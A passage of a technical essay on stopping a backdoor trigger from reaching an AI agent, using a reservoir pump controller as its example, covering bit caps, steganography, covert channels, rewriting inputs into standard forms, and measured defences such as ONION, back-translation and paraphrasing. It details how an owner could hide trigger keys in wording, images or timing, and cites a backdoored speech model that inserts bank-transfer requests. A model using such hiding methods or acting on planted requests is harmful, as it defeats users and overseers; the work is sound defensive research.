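If disturbances are unbounded, a large enough storm will eventually push the level outside the expected range, and this simple method never recovers. Kostina and colleagues solve this by occasionally using the bit to report whether the level is still within range, and widening the range until it is. The controller has to store earlier bits to interpret the latest one, and that memory counts towards the cap.

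Keeping the level bounded is also a modest goal. Kostina and Hassibi generalise an earlier formula for how many bits a given quality of control requires. For one unstable mode with bell-curve disturbances, where only the mean squared deviation *b* matters and corrections are free, it reduces to

R(b) = log₂ λ + ½ log₂(b / (b − σ²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the disturbance and also the lowest *b* any controller could reach, even with unlimited information. With λ = 1.5, the reservoir agent needs at least 1.1 bits a week to keep *b* to twice this minimum, 2.3 to get within 10% of it and 3.9 to get within 1%.

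Only a system with very many unstable modes would exceed the neighbour's limits. A hundred modes that each double at every step would need more than 100 bits per step. But the designer could let the controller act ten times as often. Each mode would then grow by only a tenth of a doubling between messages, and the controller would need just over 10 bits per message. The total number of bits over time stays the same, so it again matters whether the agent can remember.

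### One bit of advice about the future

An online algorithm has to make each decision before it sees the next request. It is judged by its competitive ratio, which measures how far its result can fall short of the best possible with all the requests known in advance. *Online Algorithms with Advice* (Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues, 2017) surveys a version in which a trusted oracle that knows the future gives the algorithm some bits of advice. The oracle can encode any information in those bits, so a proof that a given number of bits is too few rules out every summary of that length.

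The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs $10 a day and buying them costs $100, but the skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, she never pays more than 1.9 times the least she could have paid. If she has one bit of information, whether she will ski for at least ten days, she can always choose the cheapest option.

But Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, point out that if she follows a false bit blindly, there is no limit to her loss, since she might go on renting for years. They propose that she buy on day *k* if the advice predicts a long season, and on day 10 otherwise. Her ratio is then 1 + (k − 1)/10 when the advice is true and at most 1 + 9/k when it is false. With *k* = 5 these are 1.4 and 2.8. No deterministic algorithm can improve on this trade-off even with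 unlimited advice, so a second bit would not help her. The pump's owner faces the same risk with any very short input, because a cap on the number of bits can keep out a trigger but not a false bit.

One bit can also give a deterministic algorithm a performance guarantee it would otherwise lack. Suppose an agent has to fill a container with items that arrive one at a time, and must accept or reject each on the spot. Without advice, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible load. Boyar and colleagues describe how one bit guarantees half. The bit indicates whether an item at least half the container's size is coming, and if so, the agent waits for it. Guaranteeing more than half requires advice that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

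Other problems need advice throughout. In paging, a computer has room for *k* pages of data in fast memory, and when a new page arrives it has to discard an old one. Naming the page to discard takes log₂ *k* bits, or 10 bits if there are 1,024 pages. Boyar and colleagues describe a method that uses 1 bit per request to indicate whether to keep the requested page until the next request for it. A decision can therefore need far fewer bits than the number of possible actions suggests.

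*Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (Mikkelsen, 2015) proves that the total advice for paging can't be much smaller. If the advice grows more slowly than the number of requests, the algorithm can't guarantee a better ratio than one that has no advice and makes some choices at random. The proof applies to many problems made up of repeated, independent rounds. If one round needs *b* bits, then *r* rounds need about *rb*, since otherwise the algorithm would start most rounds with almost no information.

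For repeated games, Mikkelsen gives an explicit bound. Suppose a player who knows nothing about the opponent's next move can hold the average loss to V per round. To guarantee V − ε over *n* rounds, the player needs at least

ε²n / (2 ln 2 × m²) bits,

where *m* is the largest loss possible in one round. For someone who guesses coin tosses, V is ½ and *m* is 1. To be wrong at most 10% of the time, this person needs at least 0.115 bits per toss. The rate-distortion formula gives 0.531 for the same task, so the bound is loose, but it requires no special analysis of each game.

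An agent that handles a million requests may therefore need a million bits of observation in total, but only one bit per decision. If it keeps no memory, the neighbour can test it by trying both possible inputs.

### Dividing things up with the neighbour

Trade can require far more bits. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) consider parties who must divide *L* different items between them. Each party privately knows what every possible bundle is worth to it, and an item's value may depend on what else is in the bundle (a pump is worth little without a pipe). Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure guaranteed to find the best division must also reveal a price for each of the 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles, which is more than a billion prices for 30 items.

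Accepting less than the greatest possible total value reduces the communication needed surprisingly little. To guarantee more than half of that value when dividing L items, two parties must in the worst case exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose L/2 items from L. That is 252 bits for ten items and 184,756 for twenty. But they can guarantee half with very little communication by giving everything to whoever places the higher value on the full set.

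The parties need to exchange far fewer bits if their preferences are simpler. When the items are identical, such as blocks of a thousand litres of water, each party only has to report the quantities at which its valuation rises by another step. Suppose both value the whole lot equally and round their valuations to tenths of that amount. By Nisan and Segal's formula, 2 × 10 × log₂ 101, or about 133 bits, are then enough to divide 100 blocks in a way that achieves at least 90% of the possible value. Dividing 10,000 blocks takes only about twice as many bits. Selling a single item takes fewer still, since a bid rounded to one part in a hundred takes 7 bits.

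These totals include messages in both directions, so the designer can reduce what the agent observes by having it send most of the bits. For example, the pump agent could send the neighbour its full table of valuations for ten items and let her work out the division. Her reply would take only ten bits, one per item. But the owner would have to reveal all his valuations and trust her to calculate honestly. The bounds assume that everyone follows the procedure truthfully, and a neighbour who stands to gain from a different answer might not.

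### Choosing what to keep

All these results assume that the designer knows which bits matter. When the input is a news article, somebody has to find out. The information bottleneck is a method for doing so, and *The information bottleneck method*, the paper that introduced it, already lists uses such as grouping English words by meaning and classifying documents. It takes a raw input X and a quantity of interest Y, and looks for a summary T that says as much as possible about Y while retaining as little as possible of X. In one common form, the designer minimises

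I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how many bits of summary a bit of relevant information is worth. For the pump, X could be the news and Y the best amount to pump. A good summary would drop the sport and the exact phrasing but keep a report that the dam has cracked.

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that I(T; Y) can't exceed I(X; Y) for any such summary, so compression never creates relevant information. The case for mutual information as the measure is weaker. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) remarks that this use of mutual information began as an intuition about relevance rather than as the solution to a well-defined problem, though researchers later connected it to one particular loss function. The owner's losses may follow a quite different function, as they did for the man with one dollar a week.

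A more serious flaw for the neighbour is that mutual information is an average, while a trigger key has to get through only once. Suppose a filter replaces almost every news item with the same blank message, but passes on a random 128-bit string for one item in a million. The summary retains an average of only 0.00015 bits per item, which would satisfy almost any bottleneck, yet it can carry the whole key. The item's rarity doesn't protect the neighbour, because the owner can plant it, just as he could doctor the forecast.

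The same objection applies to the other averages. Kostina and colleagues describe control schemes that use short messages for common events and longer ones for rare events, so the average rate can be very low even when message length has no upper limit. The neighbour therefore needs a bit cap instead of a limit on the average. A designer can still use the bottleneck to decide which distinctions to preserve, but should then make a fixed list of 2ᵏ summaries and block everything else.

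The bit count has to include the length of a message, which Boyar and colleagues observe can itself carry information. If a channel accepts anything from zero to three bits, it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible messages, so its cap is 3.9 bits rather than 3. Nisan and Segal warn that one number with unlimited digits can carry as much information as the sender likes, so showing the agent a single number doesn't cap the information unless the number of digits is fixed. Even an ordinary 64-bit number can hold half of a 128-bit key.

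A cap does most harm in emergencies, because an efficient code would reserve its long messages for them. Some of the controllers that Kostina and colleagues discuss keep one special symbol to signal that the system has left its normal range. The pump agent could have a similar message that makes it stop pumping and call its owner, although it would not learn that the dam had cracked. Including this message raises the number of possible observations from 128 to 129, which adds only 0.01 bits.

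### Which tasks fit

An agent without memory that observes *k* bits can respond in at most 2ᵏ different ways (ignoring random choices). A task therefore fits under a 40-bit cap only if about a trillion prepared responses would cover it, and under a 30-bit cap only if about a billion would. The table gives approximate figures for some of the examples above and for one task that involves free text.

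| Task | Bits needed | Can the neighbour test every observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent or buy | 1 | Yes |
| Keep the reservoir within 1% of the best possible control | at least 4 a week | Yes |
| Read one bid, to one part in a hundred | 7 | Yes |
| Divide 100 identical blocks, for 90% of the value | up to 67 from each side | No, though a 128-bit key would not fit |
| Divide ten different items, for more than half the value | at least 252 in total | Only if the other side does the calculation |
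| Translate a page of 3,000 characters | about 3,000 | No |

The last figure uses a common estimate of one bit per character for English text. Almost every page needs its own translation, so no encoding can bring the task anywhere near 128 bits. The same is true of fixing a fault in unfamiliar software, checking a contract for unusual clauses or writing a considered reply to a letter. The right response in these tasks depends on details that nobody could have listed beforehand, so the agent has to see those details, and it can then also see a key hidden among them.

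By contrast, setting a level, accepting or refusing an offer, or choosing from a menu usually needs far fewer bits than the cap allows. The menu can be long and its entries elaborate, because the cap applies only to what reaches the agent after the neighbour's test. If the owner builds a library of a million standard agreements into the published model, a 20-bit message is enough to select one. The pump agent could then trade water on terms that both farms had drafted in advance, but it could not consider a new kind of bargain proposed in July.

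## Finding the spare room in each input

The reservoir agent needs only a few bits for each decision, but its inputs can hold far more. A gauge reports more digits than the pump can use, and a neighbour offering to swap water can word the offer in many ways. Spare entropy is this variation that the task doesn't need, and it could carry a trigger key. To find it, a designer has to list every input and compare the bits each one can hold with the bits the task uses.

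The table does this for the reservoir agent, supposing that the owner has also pointed a camera at the dam.

| Input | Form in which it arrives | Bits it can hold | What the task uses | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading | 64-bit number | 64 | One of 32 steps | 5 |
| Forecast | One of four values | 2 | All four values | 2 |
| Free-text message | 500 lower-case letters and spaces | 2,377 | Kind of message, amount, week | 16 |
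| Camera image | 256 × 256 pixels in 24-bit colour | 1,572,864 | Whether the dam looks sound | 1 |
| Timestamp | 64-bit number | 64 | Day of the week | 3 |

The 16 bits for the message cover eight kinds of message (3 bits), an amount in hundredths of the weekly quota (7 bits) and any week of the year (6 bits). A news feed would add another row like this one.

The last column adds up to 27 bits. If the agent takes a second per answer, a thousand machines could test every combination in under two days. The raw inputs can hold about 1.6 million bits, enough for more than 12,000 keys of 128 bits.

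A bit cap has to count everything an input can hold. But if the owner fills a message with random letters, anyone who reads it will notice. A trigger that has to look ordinary can use only the variation found in ordinary inputs, which for text and images is much less than the input can hold.

### Text

If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character of English would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. English carries far less because it is predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, trying again after each mistake. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. An identical guesser could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses each character took, so a list of those numbers contains the same information as the passage. Most of the numbers are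 ones, so the list takes few bits to store. From the results when the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

Researchers now use language models as the guesser and get similar figures. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token on 925 short stories, which is 0.9 bits per character at four characters per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also got results within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context, but found that the figure keeps falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters. As the context grows, more tokens become almost certain. The owner can't hide anything in those tokens without producing odd text, so he has to use the places where a writer has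 a real choice, such as a synonym or the order of two clauses.

A designer can estimate the ordinary variation in an agent's own inputs by compressing a sample of them. This gives an upper estimate, which a better compressor would lower. *StateSMix* (2026) reports about 1.99 bits per byte on a standard extract from Wikipedia for xz, a common compression program, and 1.17 for CMIX, which is much slower. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports 0.918 on the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, using a small language model. The model was probably trained on that book, so a new letter from the neighbour would compress less well.

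A 128-bit key fits in 128 characters of natural English, or about 23 words, at one bit per character. Using Shannon's range, the key would need 98 to 213 characters. The 500-character message in the table could hold three or four keys and still read like a normal letter.

Some of this variation is content and some is only wording. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed a language model's answers to about 7% of their original size. When they first had a model rewrite each answer succinctly, that fell to 3.4% to 3.9%, so about half the bits had encoded phrasing and detail that the rewrite dropped. At 8 bits per character, a 500-character message takes 4,000 bits, and the same percentages would leave about 290 bits before rewriting and 136 to 156 after. Even the succinct version could hold a key. People's letters are usually less predictable than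 a model's answers, so they would probably leave more bits.

### Images

Most of the bits in a photograph describe detail too fine to matter for the task. Changing the lowest bit of a colour value alters it by one part in 255, which nobody can see. A 256 × 256 pixel picture has 196,608 such bits, enough for 1,536 128-bit keys. In Kalavasis and colleagues' simplest example of a backdoor, the lowest bits of the input contain both a password and the answer the attacker wants.

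Image compression removes much of this detail. According to *Ultra-Low Bitrate Perceptual Image Compression with Shallow Encoder* (2025), the most aggressive methods usually aim for less than 0.05 bits per pixel, or about 3,300 bits for this picture. In *Generative Latent Coding for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) report high visual quality below 0.04 bits per pixel for natural images and below 0.01 for faces.

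Some learned codes are smaller still. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one that represents an image by 32 tokens, each chosen from a list of 4,096, for a fixed size of 32 × 12 = 384 bits. They found that lighting, background blur and sharpness each depend mainly on one token position, and that copying that token from another picture transfers the property. An agent that only checks whether the dam is standing doesn't need the lighting token, but an owner who controls the camera could send about 12 bits through it by varying the lighting, if he can produce all 4,096 values.

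*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest code in this line of work, producing a recognisable picture from as few as 16 bits. A vision-language model judged the results. As the number of bits fell, the pictures stayed natural and easy to recognise but looked less like the originals, because the decoder fills in whatever the code leaves out. With 16 bits, the pump agent might see a convincing picture of a sound dam when the real one has a crack. The 16-bit figure is also an estimated average, not a limit on each picture.

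The next table gives the amount of each kind of input that holds 128 bits.

| Carrier | Amount that holds 128 bits |
|---|---|
| Random lower-case letters and spaces | 27 characters |
| Natural English | about 128 characters |
| Raw 24-bit pixels | 6 pixels |
| Lowest bit of each colour value | 43 pixels |
| Image compressed to 0.04 bits per pixel | a patch of about 57 × 57 pixels |
| 32-token image code | 11 tokens |

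### Hiding a key in ordinary messages

The neighbour might want to block only the inputs that look suspicious and leave the rest unchanged. The theory of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, shows when this can work.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the inspector's task as a statistical test between two explanations: either a message is ordinary, or the sender has hidden something in it. How well any inspector can do depends on the relative entropy between the two cases,

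D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/S(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of message *x* in ordinary correspondence and S(x) is its probability when the sender is hiding something. If D is zero, the two cases look exactly alike and no inspector can do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. More generally, an inspector who never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the hidden messages.

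Suppose a weekly water bulletin opens with "This week" three times in four and with "In the past week" otherwise. The owner takes over writing it and uses the choice of opening to send one random bit per bulletin, so each opening now appears half the time. D is then 0.19 bits per bulletin. After ten bulletins it reaches 1.9 bits, and an inspector who never makes a false accusation would miss him at least 27% of the time. If the two openings had been equally common from the start, he could have sent one bit a week indefinitely without leaving any statistical trace.

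Nobody can write down the exact probabilities of letters or photographs, so later work uses a weaker requirement. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) require only that no efficient inspector can tell messages that hide something from ordinary ones. They describe this as a game in which a prisoner, Alice, writes to Bob while a warden tries to detect whether her letters hide anything, and they prove that Alice can win if one-way functions exist. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that she needs both one-way functions and some way to draw samples of ordinary messages. The owner already needs a one-way function to hide his key in the weights.

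In rejection sampling, Alice and Bob share a secret function that turns any document into a few random-looking bits. Alice writes ordinary documents until one happens to give the bits she wants, then sends that one. She never alters a document, so the warden has nothing unusual to find.

Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) showed in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that to hide *w* bits in each document, a sender who can only sample the channel must draw at least about c × 2ʷ documents for each one sent. The constant *c* approaches 0.18 as the scheme becomes more secure and reliable. Their own scheme needs 2ʷ, so nobody can improve on it by much. In that scheme, a document fails to convey its bits with a probability of about 2ʷ⁻ʰ, where *h* is the channel's min-entropy, so *w* must be well below *h*.

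By these figures, the owner couldn't hide a 128-bit key in a single document by sampling, because he would need about 10³⁸ drafts. But he could treat each sentence as a document and hide 8 bits in each of 16 sentences. That takes about 16 × 256 = 4,096 draft sentences, which a language model can write in minutes. If each sentence has a min-entropy of 20 bits, the whole key gets through 99.6% of the time. The four-valued forecast is much less useful to him because its min-entropy is 1 bit. To keep the forecasts at their usual frequencies, he would have to spread the key over well over a hundred days.

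The lower bound applies only to a sender who knows nothing about the channel beyond its min-entropy and what he can sample. A language model gives the probability of every possible next word, so the owner can do better by running a text compressor in reverse. He treats the random key as a compressed file and "decompresses" it into fluent text. This takes one pass and only about one character per bit. But any difference between the model's style and the supposed author's could give him away. He can avoid this risk by choosing from genuine news items instead of composing new ones.

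The agent also has to read the key. Text has no last digits to alter, so Kalavasis and colleagues' result for language models relies on a steganographic function to read it. If the owner has published the weights, the neighbour may be able to work out how the agent turns a letter into bits. That wouldn't let her identify the trigger, because ordinary letters also turn into random-looking strings. She would need the key itself, or a way to run the agent's check separately.

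### Filtering and removing

A filter that looks for suspicious inputs can therefore fail in principle. It may catch a careless owner's trigger, such as a string of random characters or a rare symbol. But if triggers have the same distribution as ordinary letters, the filter can block them only by blocking ordinary letters just as often.

Cachin's work and that of Dedić and colleagues both assume a passive inspector, who reads messages without changing them. The neighbour can change them. If she converts every letter into one of the 2¹⁶ combinations in the first table, at most 16 bits per letter reach the agent. She doesn't have to recognise the trigger or know what ordinary letters look like, and the limit would hold even against an owner with unlimited computing power. The limit depends on the conversion being done honestly and on the agent seeing nothing else. The ways of removing spare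 entropy differ in how well they meet those conditions.

Changing an input at random gives a weaker guarantee than limiting the number of different observations, which holds whatever code the owner uses. If the neighbour swaps some of the synonyms in a letter, she corrupts some of the owner's bits, but he can make the trigger longer by adding redundancy so that the agent still recovers the key. Dedić and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes for this purpose when a channel is unreliable. Hopper and colleagues' first scheme hides one bit per document and gets at least a quarter of the bits wrong, so it needs about five documents for each bit of the key, or about 640 documents for a 128-bit key.

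### A single short message

Computer security researchers have long tried to close covert channels, which are ways of communicating that a system's designers never intended. The usual measure of their danger is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably over the long run. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that capacity can badly understate the danger. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. The average rate after *n* bits is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which tends to zero, so the channel has zero capacity, but it still delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. They also describe a zero-capacity channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Hidden triggers pose a similar problem, since a trigger key has to get through only once.

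Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion, to be used alongside capacity. A designer states how long a message would have to be to be dangerous, and how quickly and accurately it would have to arrive. In the reservoir example, a key is long enough to be dangerous if the neighbour cannot test for it, which for a language model means anything over about 30 bits. The time limit is the whole period of the promise, because a key that takes three months to arrive can still ruin her August crop. The owner may send the bits through the timing of messages as well as their content. An exact check needs every bit to be right, but the owner can use error correction, so the neighbour can't rely on a noisy channel to spoil the key.

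Adding noise to disrupt a covert channel continually slows honest users, but it may only delay the secret message. In one worked example, several users share a database, and an update succeeds only if all of them agree to it. One user can secretly signal to another by agreeing or refusing, and the system can disrupt these signals by making users refuse at random. With 15 users who each refuse 10% of the time, an honest update takes 4.9 attempts on average. The covert channel still has a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, so a 128-bit message could get through in about 870 attempts.

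Moskowitz and Kang conclude that practical high-security systems can never be entirely free of covert channels. DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, considers it reasonable to say that they can't be completely removed without significant operational cost. Both are discussing large systems with many users and many purposes. A pump controller with 27 bits of input is a much easier case, but it becomes easier by giving up most of the information its inputs could provide.

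### Variation that might matter

The inventory depends on what the task needs, which is often a matter of judgement. Suppose the neighbour writes either "Twenty thousand litres is all I can spare" or "I was thinking of perhaps twenty thousand litres". The 16-bit form records the same offer for both. A good negotiator would probably accept the first but ask for more after the second, so leaving out the tone could mean less water for the owner.

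The designer could add a four-step scale for how firm the offer sounds, which takes 2 bits. But an offer can also sound urgent or resentful, or hint at a favour from last year. Ten such scales would raise the total from 27 bits to 47, which is more than the neighbour can test even on a fast controller, and the scales might still omit the one remark that mattered. Images pose the same difficulty, because a dark sky is irrelevant to whether the dam is standing but might warn of a storm that the forecast missed.

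One way to settle such cases is to remove the variation and measure whether the agent does worse. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the more compressible version of an answer did not reduce its quality on a mathematics benchmark or a coding benchmark. Answers on these benchmarks are easy to score because each problem has a correct answer. Negotiations are harder to score because they have no answer key, and hearing a hesitant tone may help the agent only against certain opponents or in a dry year.

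The owner can also send a signal through variation that the task needs. He could choose among genuine news reports and leave them unaltered, and 256 equally likely choices would give him 8 bits. The amount and the week in an offer can carry a signal just as its phrasing can. Removing all the spare entropy therefore still leaves the input that the task requires, which the neighbour has to test.

She and the owner also have opposite incentives when they judge what is spare. If his agent negotiates badly because it can't hear tone, she loses nothing, so she may class too much as spare. He may insist that it has to read her letters and the news word for word. He might honestly believe the agent needs this to bargain well, but he would make the same demand if he had hidden a trigger in the wording.

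## Rewriting inputs into a standard form

The neighbour can rewrite each letter as a standard statement of what it means for the task, and show the agent only that statement. "I could let you have twenty thousand litres in week 32" and "Week 32: 20,000 l, yours if you want it" would both become "Offer: 20,000 litres, week 32". This method, called canonicalization, removes anything the owner hid in the wording, because the agent reads the same sentence in both cases.

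### Why a list of forms sets a cap

A rewriter is a function *c* that takes any input *x* and returns a form c(x) from a list of N forms fixed in advance. If the agent observes only c(x), it receives at most log₂ N bits of information about *x*. The agent can't react differently to two inputs that have the same form, so even someone who controls the input completely can choose only which of the N forms the agent sees. With the 16-bit form for letters, N is 65,536.

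An ideal rewriter gives the same form to all inputs that mean the same for the task. Otherwise some spare entropy gets through, although the cap still holds because it counts every form on the list. A designer can check for this by asking several people to word the same offer and comparing the resulting forms. An ideal rewriter also gives different forms to inputs that call for different actions, so that the agent keeps the information it needs. The designer can test this by comparing the agent's decisions with and without the rewriter.

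The list also has to include outcomes such as "unreadable" and "no letter today", because the owner could signal with those too.

### Rewriting without a list

Many published defences change the input without limiting the number of possible results. Paraphrasing restates a text in other words, and back-translation translates it into another language and back. Saving an image again at lower quality discards fine detail, and adding noise blurs it. All of these can disturb a trigger, but a paraphrased letter of 500 lower-case characters and spaces can still take as many forms as the original, so in principle it can hold the same 2,377 bits.

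A paraphraser that always gives the same output for the same input barely slows the owner down if he has a copy of it. He can use rejection sampling as before, except that he paraphrases each draft first and checks the paraphrase.

A paraphraser that makes random choices is harder for an attacker to plan for, but he can compensate by adding redundancy. The random errors reduce how much information each hidden bit carries, according to the capacity formula for a binary symmetric channel. If 30% of the bits arrive wrong, independently of one another, a 128-bit key needs at least about 1,080 hidden bits. At 45%, it needs about 17,700. The paraphraser blocks all the information only if the bits are wrong exactly half the time, and the defender can't guarantee that for a code she hasn't seen.

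Image compression caps how much information an image can pass to the agent if it gives every image a code of the same fixed length and the agent sees only a standard decoder's output. But the 32-token code described earlier holds 384 bits, enough for three 128-bit keys.

### Records, text and images

Records are the easiest inputs to standardise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The seller has planted a backdoor that lets any return through if the filer writes the address in a particular way, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". If there are three ways to write "East", two to write "64th" and four to write "Street", the address can be written in 24 ways, and the choice among them can encode about 4.6 bits. A return with 28 fields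 like this could hold a 128-bit key.

The tax authority could block this by looking up each address in a postal register and giving the model only the entry number. For other fields, the rewriter converts everything to the same units, rounds it to the precision the task needs and moves values outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. It drops unrecognised fields. It should then write a new record from these values, because an edited copy of the old one might keep stray spaces, trailing zeros or hidden file data.

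Rewriting text into a standard form requires a reader, which can be a person or a language model. The designer first lists the meanings that matter. The reader then fills in a form with the kind of message, the amount and the week, and a simple program checks that every entry is on the list. If one isn't, the program returns "unreadable". Otherwise it produces the one sentence assigned to that form. The agent still reads English, but only 65,536 different sentences. It loses whatever the list leaves out, such as the tone of an offer, and it receives any mistakes the reader makes.

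A classifier can assign a label to each image, and the program then shows the agent a stock picture for that label instead of the original. With one stock picture of an intact dam and one of a cracked dam, the camera gives the agent exactly 1 bit. This is useful when an agent accepts only images and retraining it would be expensive.

### Who runs the rewriter

The owner's model must not do the rewriting. The rewriter sees the original letter, so a backdoored one could detect a key in it and signal this to the agent. If the rewriter produces free text, it can include instructions for the agent.

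A model that rewrites inputs can itself have a backdoor, as Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed with speech recognition in *You Are the Trigger*. An accurate transcript is close to a standard form because it leaves out the voice. Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript whenever one particular actor spoke. The compromised version of Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech recogniser, added the request in 93.2% of 190 new recordings of the actor and 1.7% of recordings of other people. The researchers then gave transcripts containing the request to four commercial language models acting as agents in a simulated bank. These agents had no backdoor, but they made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the model.

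If an honest program enforces a fixed list of forms, a dishonest reader can only choose the wrong form, which can't break the quota if the neighbour has tested every form. But the wrong form can still misrepresent the letter. In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to add or remove a "not" when the actor spoke. It did this in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible, compared with 1.6% for other speakers. A reader like this could turn an acceptance into a refusal and lose the owner a deal.

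The program that enforces the list can be short enough for both sides to read in full. The reader is much harder to inspect, so it should belong to the neighbour or to someone both sides trust, and the agent must have no other access to the letter. Starting from a public model doesn't make the reader safe, but further training may help. When Krčo and colleagues trained backdoored copies of Whisper-medium on clean speech, the backdoor's success rate for two speakers fell from 55.4% and 66.4% to at most 2.3%. The same method was much less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio, where training on one clean dataset left success rates of 19.2% and 45.7%.

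### Deleting words that don't fit

Early defences for text looked for words that seemed out of place. ONION, from 2021, uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how much more natural the text becomes when each word is removed in turn. It deletes any word whose removal makes the text much more natural. This suits triggers that are rare words unrelated to the sentence around them.

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested ONION on two newer models, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They planted backdoors by altering 20% of 52,000 training examples so that the models replied rudely when a trigger appeared. They tried 218 new instructions with each trigger and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table gives the attack success rate with and without ONION.

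| Trigger | Llama2-7B, no filter | Llama2-7B, ONION | Qwen3-8B, no filter | Qwen3-8B, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 29.4% | 48.6% | 33.5% |
| Fixed, ordinary sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 53.7% | 60.6% | 31.8% |

ONION helped most against the rare-token trigger on Llama2-7B, which is the type of trigger it was built for. It did little when the trigger was an ordinary sentence, where no single word stands out, or a sentence structure, which doesn't depend on any particular word. The filter lowered accuracy on ordinary instructions by at most 3.8 percentage points.

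The results were worse for backdoors that made the model refuse to answer. On Qwen3-8B, ONION raised the attack success rate for three of the four triggers, including from 42.2% to 60.6% for the rare token. Instructions with missing words may be harder to answer, which could have led to more refusals. For the pump agent, a filter that deletes the wrong word from an offer could do as much damage as a trigger.

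### Translating there and back

Back-translation changes the whole text. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a detector by translating each request from English into German and back, then comparing the model's answers to the two versions. If the translation breaks a trigger, the answers should differ in meaning, so a large difference suggests that the original request contained a trigger. The backdoors in these tests made models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

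On Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs by mistake, back-translation caught 98% to 99% of inputs containing a long trigger. When the trigger was a phrase, it caught 24% on one set of requests and 49% on another. When the trigger was a single word, it caught 56% and 69%. Long triggers may have been easier to catch because they give the translation more words to change. But on two other models, back-translation caught only 46% to 70% of inputs with long triggers.

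Detection also depended on the text around the trigger. On one model that came with a backdoor from an earlier competition, back-translation caught every triggered input from one set of requests but only 22% from the other. The neighbour couldn't rely on a defence this variable, since the owner can choose the letter that carries his trigger. He could also choose a trigger based on sentence structure. Against one of these, back-translation scored 65.5 and ONION scored 75.8, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

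These are detection rates, so they give only indirect evidence of how often translation disables a backdoor. A high rate means the model usually answered the translated request differently from the original. The method also raises a false alarm on one ordinary request in twenty, and the model has to answer each request twice.

### An emoji that survived paraphrasing

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) provides a more direct test. Masked diffusion models start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, whereas most language models write from left to right. The attack changes the training process itself, so the attacker needs the kind of control that the reservoir's owner has. Cao and colleagues used it on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, with an emoji as the trigger.

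Without a defence, the trigger worked every time. When a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, paraphrased the prompts, the attack success rate fell only to 94.92%. The share of ordinary questions that the attacked model answered acceptably fell from 82.81% to 66.41%. Paraphrasing therefore stopped only about 13 attacks in every 256, but led to 42 fewer acceptable answers on the 256 questions used to measure quality.

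The trigger survived because the paraphraser tended to keep the emoji. In an example from Cao and colleagues, it rewrote a request for advice on algorithms and left the emoji in place. This is reasonable for a paraphraser, since an emoji can be part of what someone means. A rewriter limited to a fixed list of sentences would have removed the emoji, unless the designer had included emojis in the list.

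Quality may have fallen because many instructions in this dataset contain the material to work on, such as a sentence to correct, and rewording that material could change the right answer. A letter offering water has fewer details that rewording could alter in a way that matters, so the 16-point loss may not apply to the pump agent.

Cao and colleagues also tried deleting a random share of the words and word pieces in each prompt. When they deleted less than 10%, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in most cases. When they deleted 10% or more, the share of acceptable answers fell below 60%. Even a clean model's share fell from 85.31% with intact prompts to below 70%.

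Deleting 10% of tokens at random blocks too few triggers to justify the information it destroys. A single-token trigger survives 90% of the time. A key spread over eight tokens survives intact 43% of the time, and its owner could repeat it to improve his chances. The agent also loses about a tenth of the tokens in each letter, including some of the amounts and dates.

### Styles and voices

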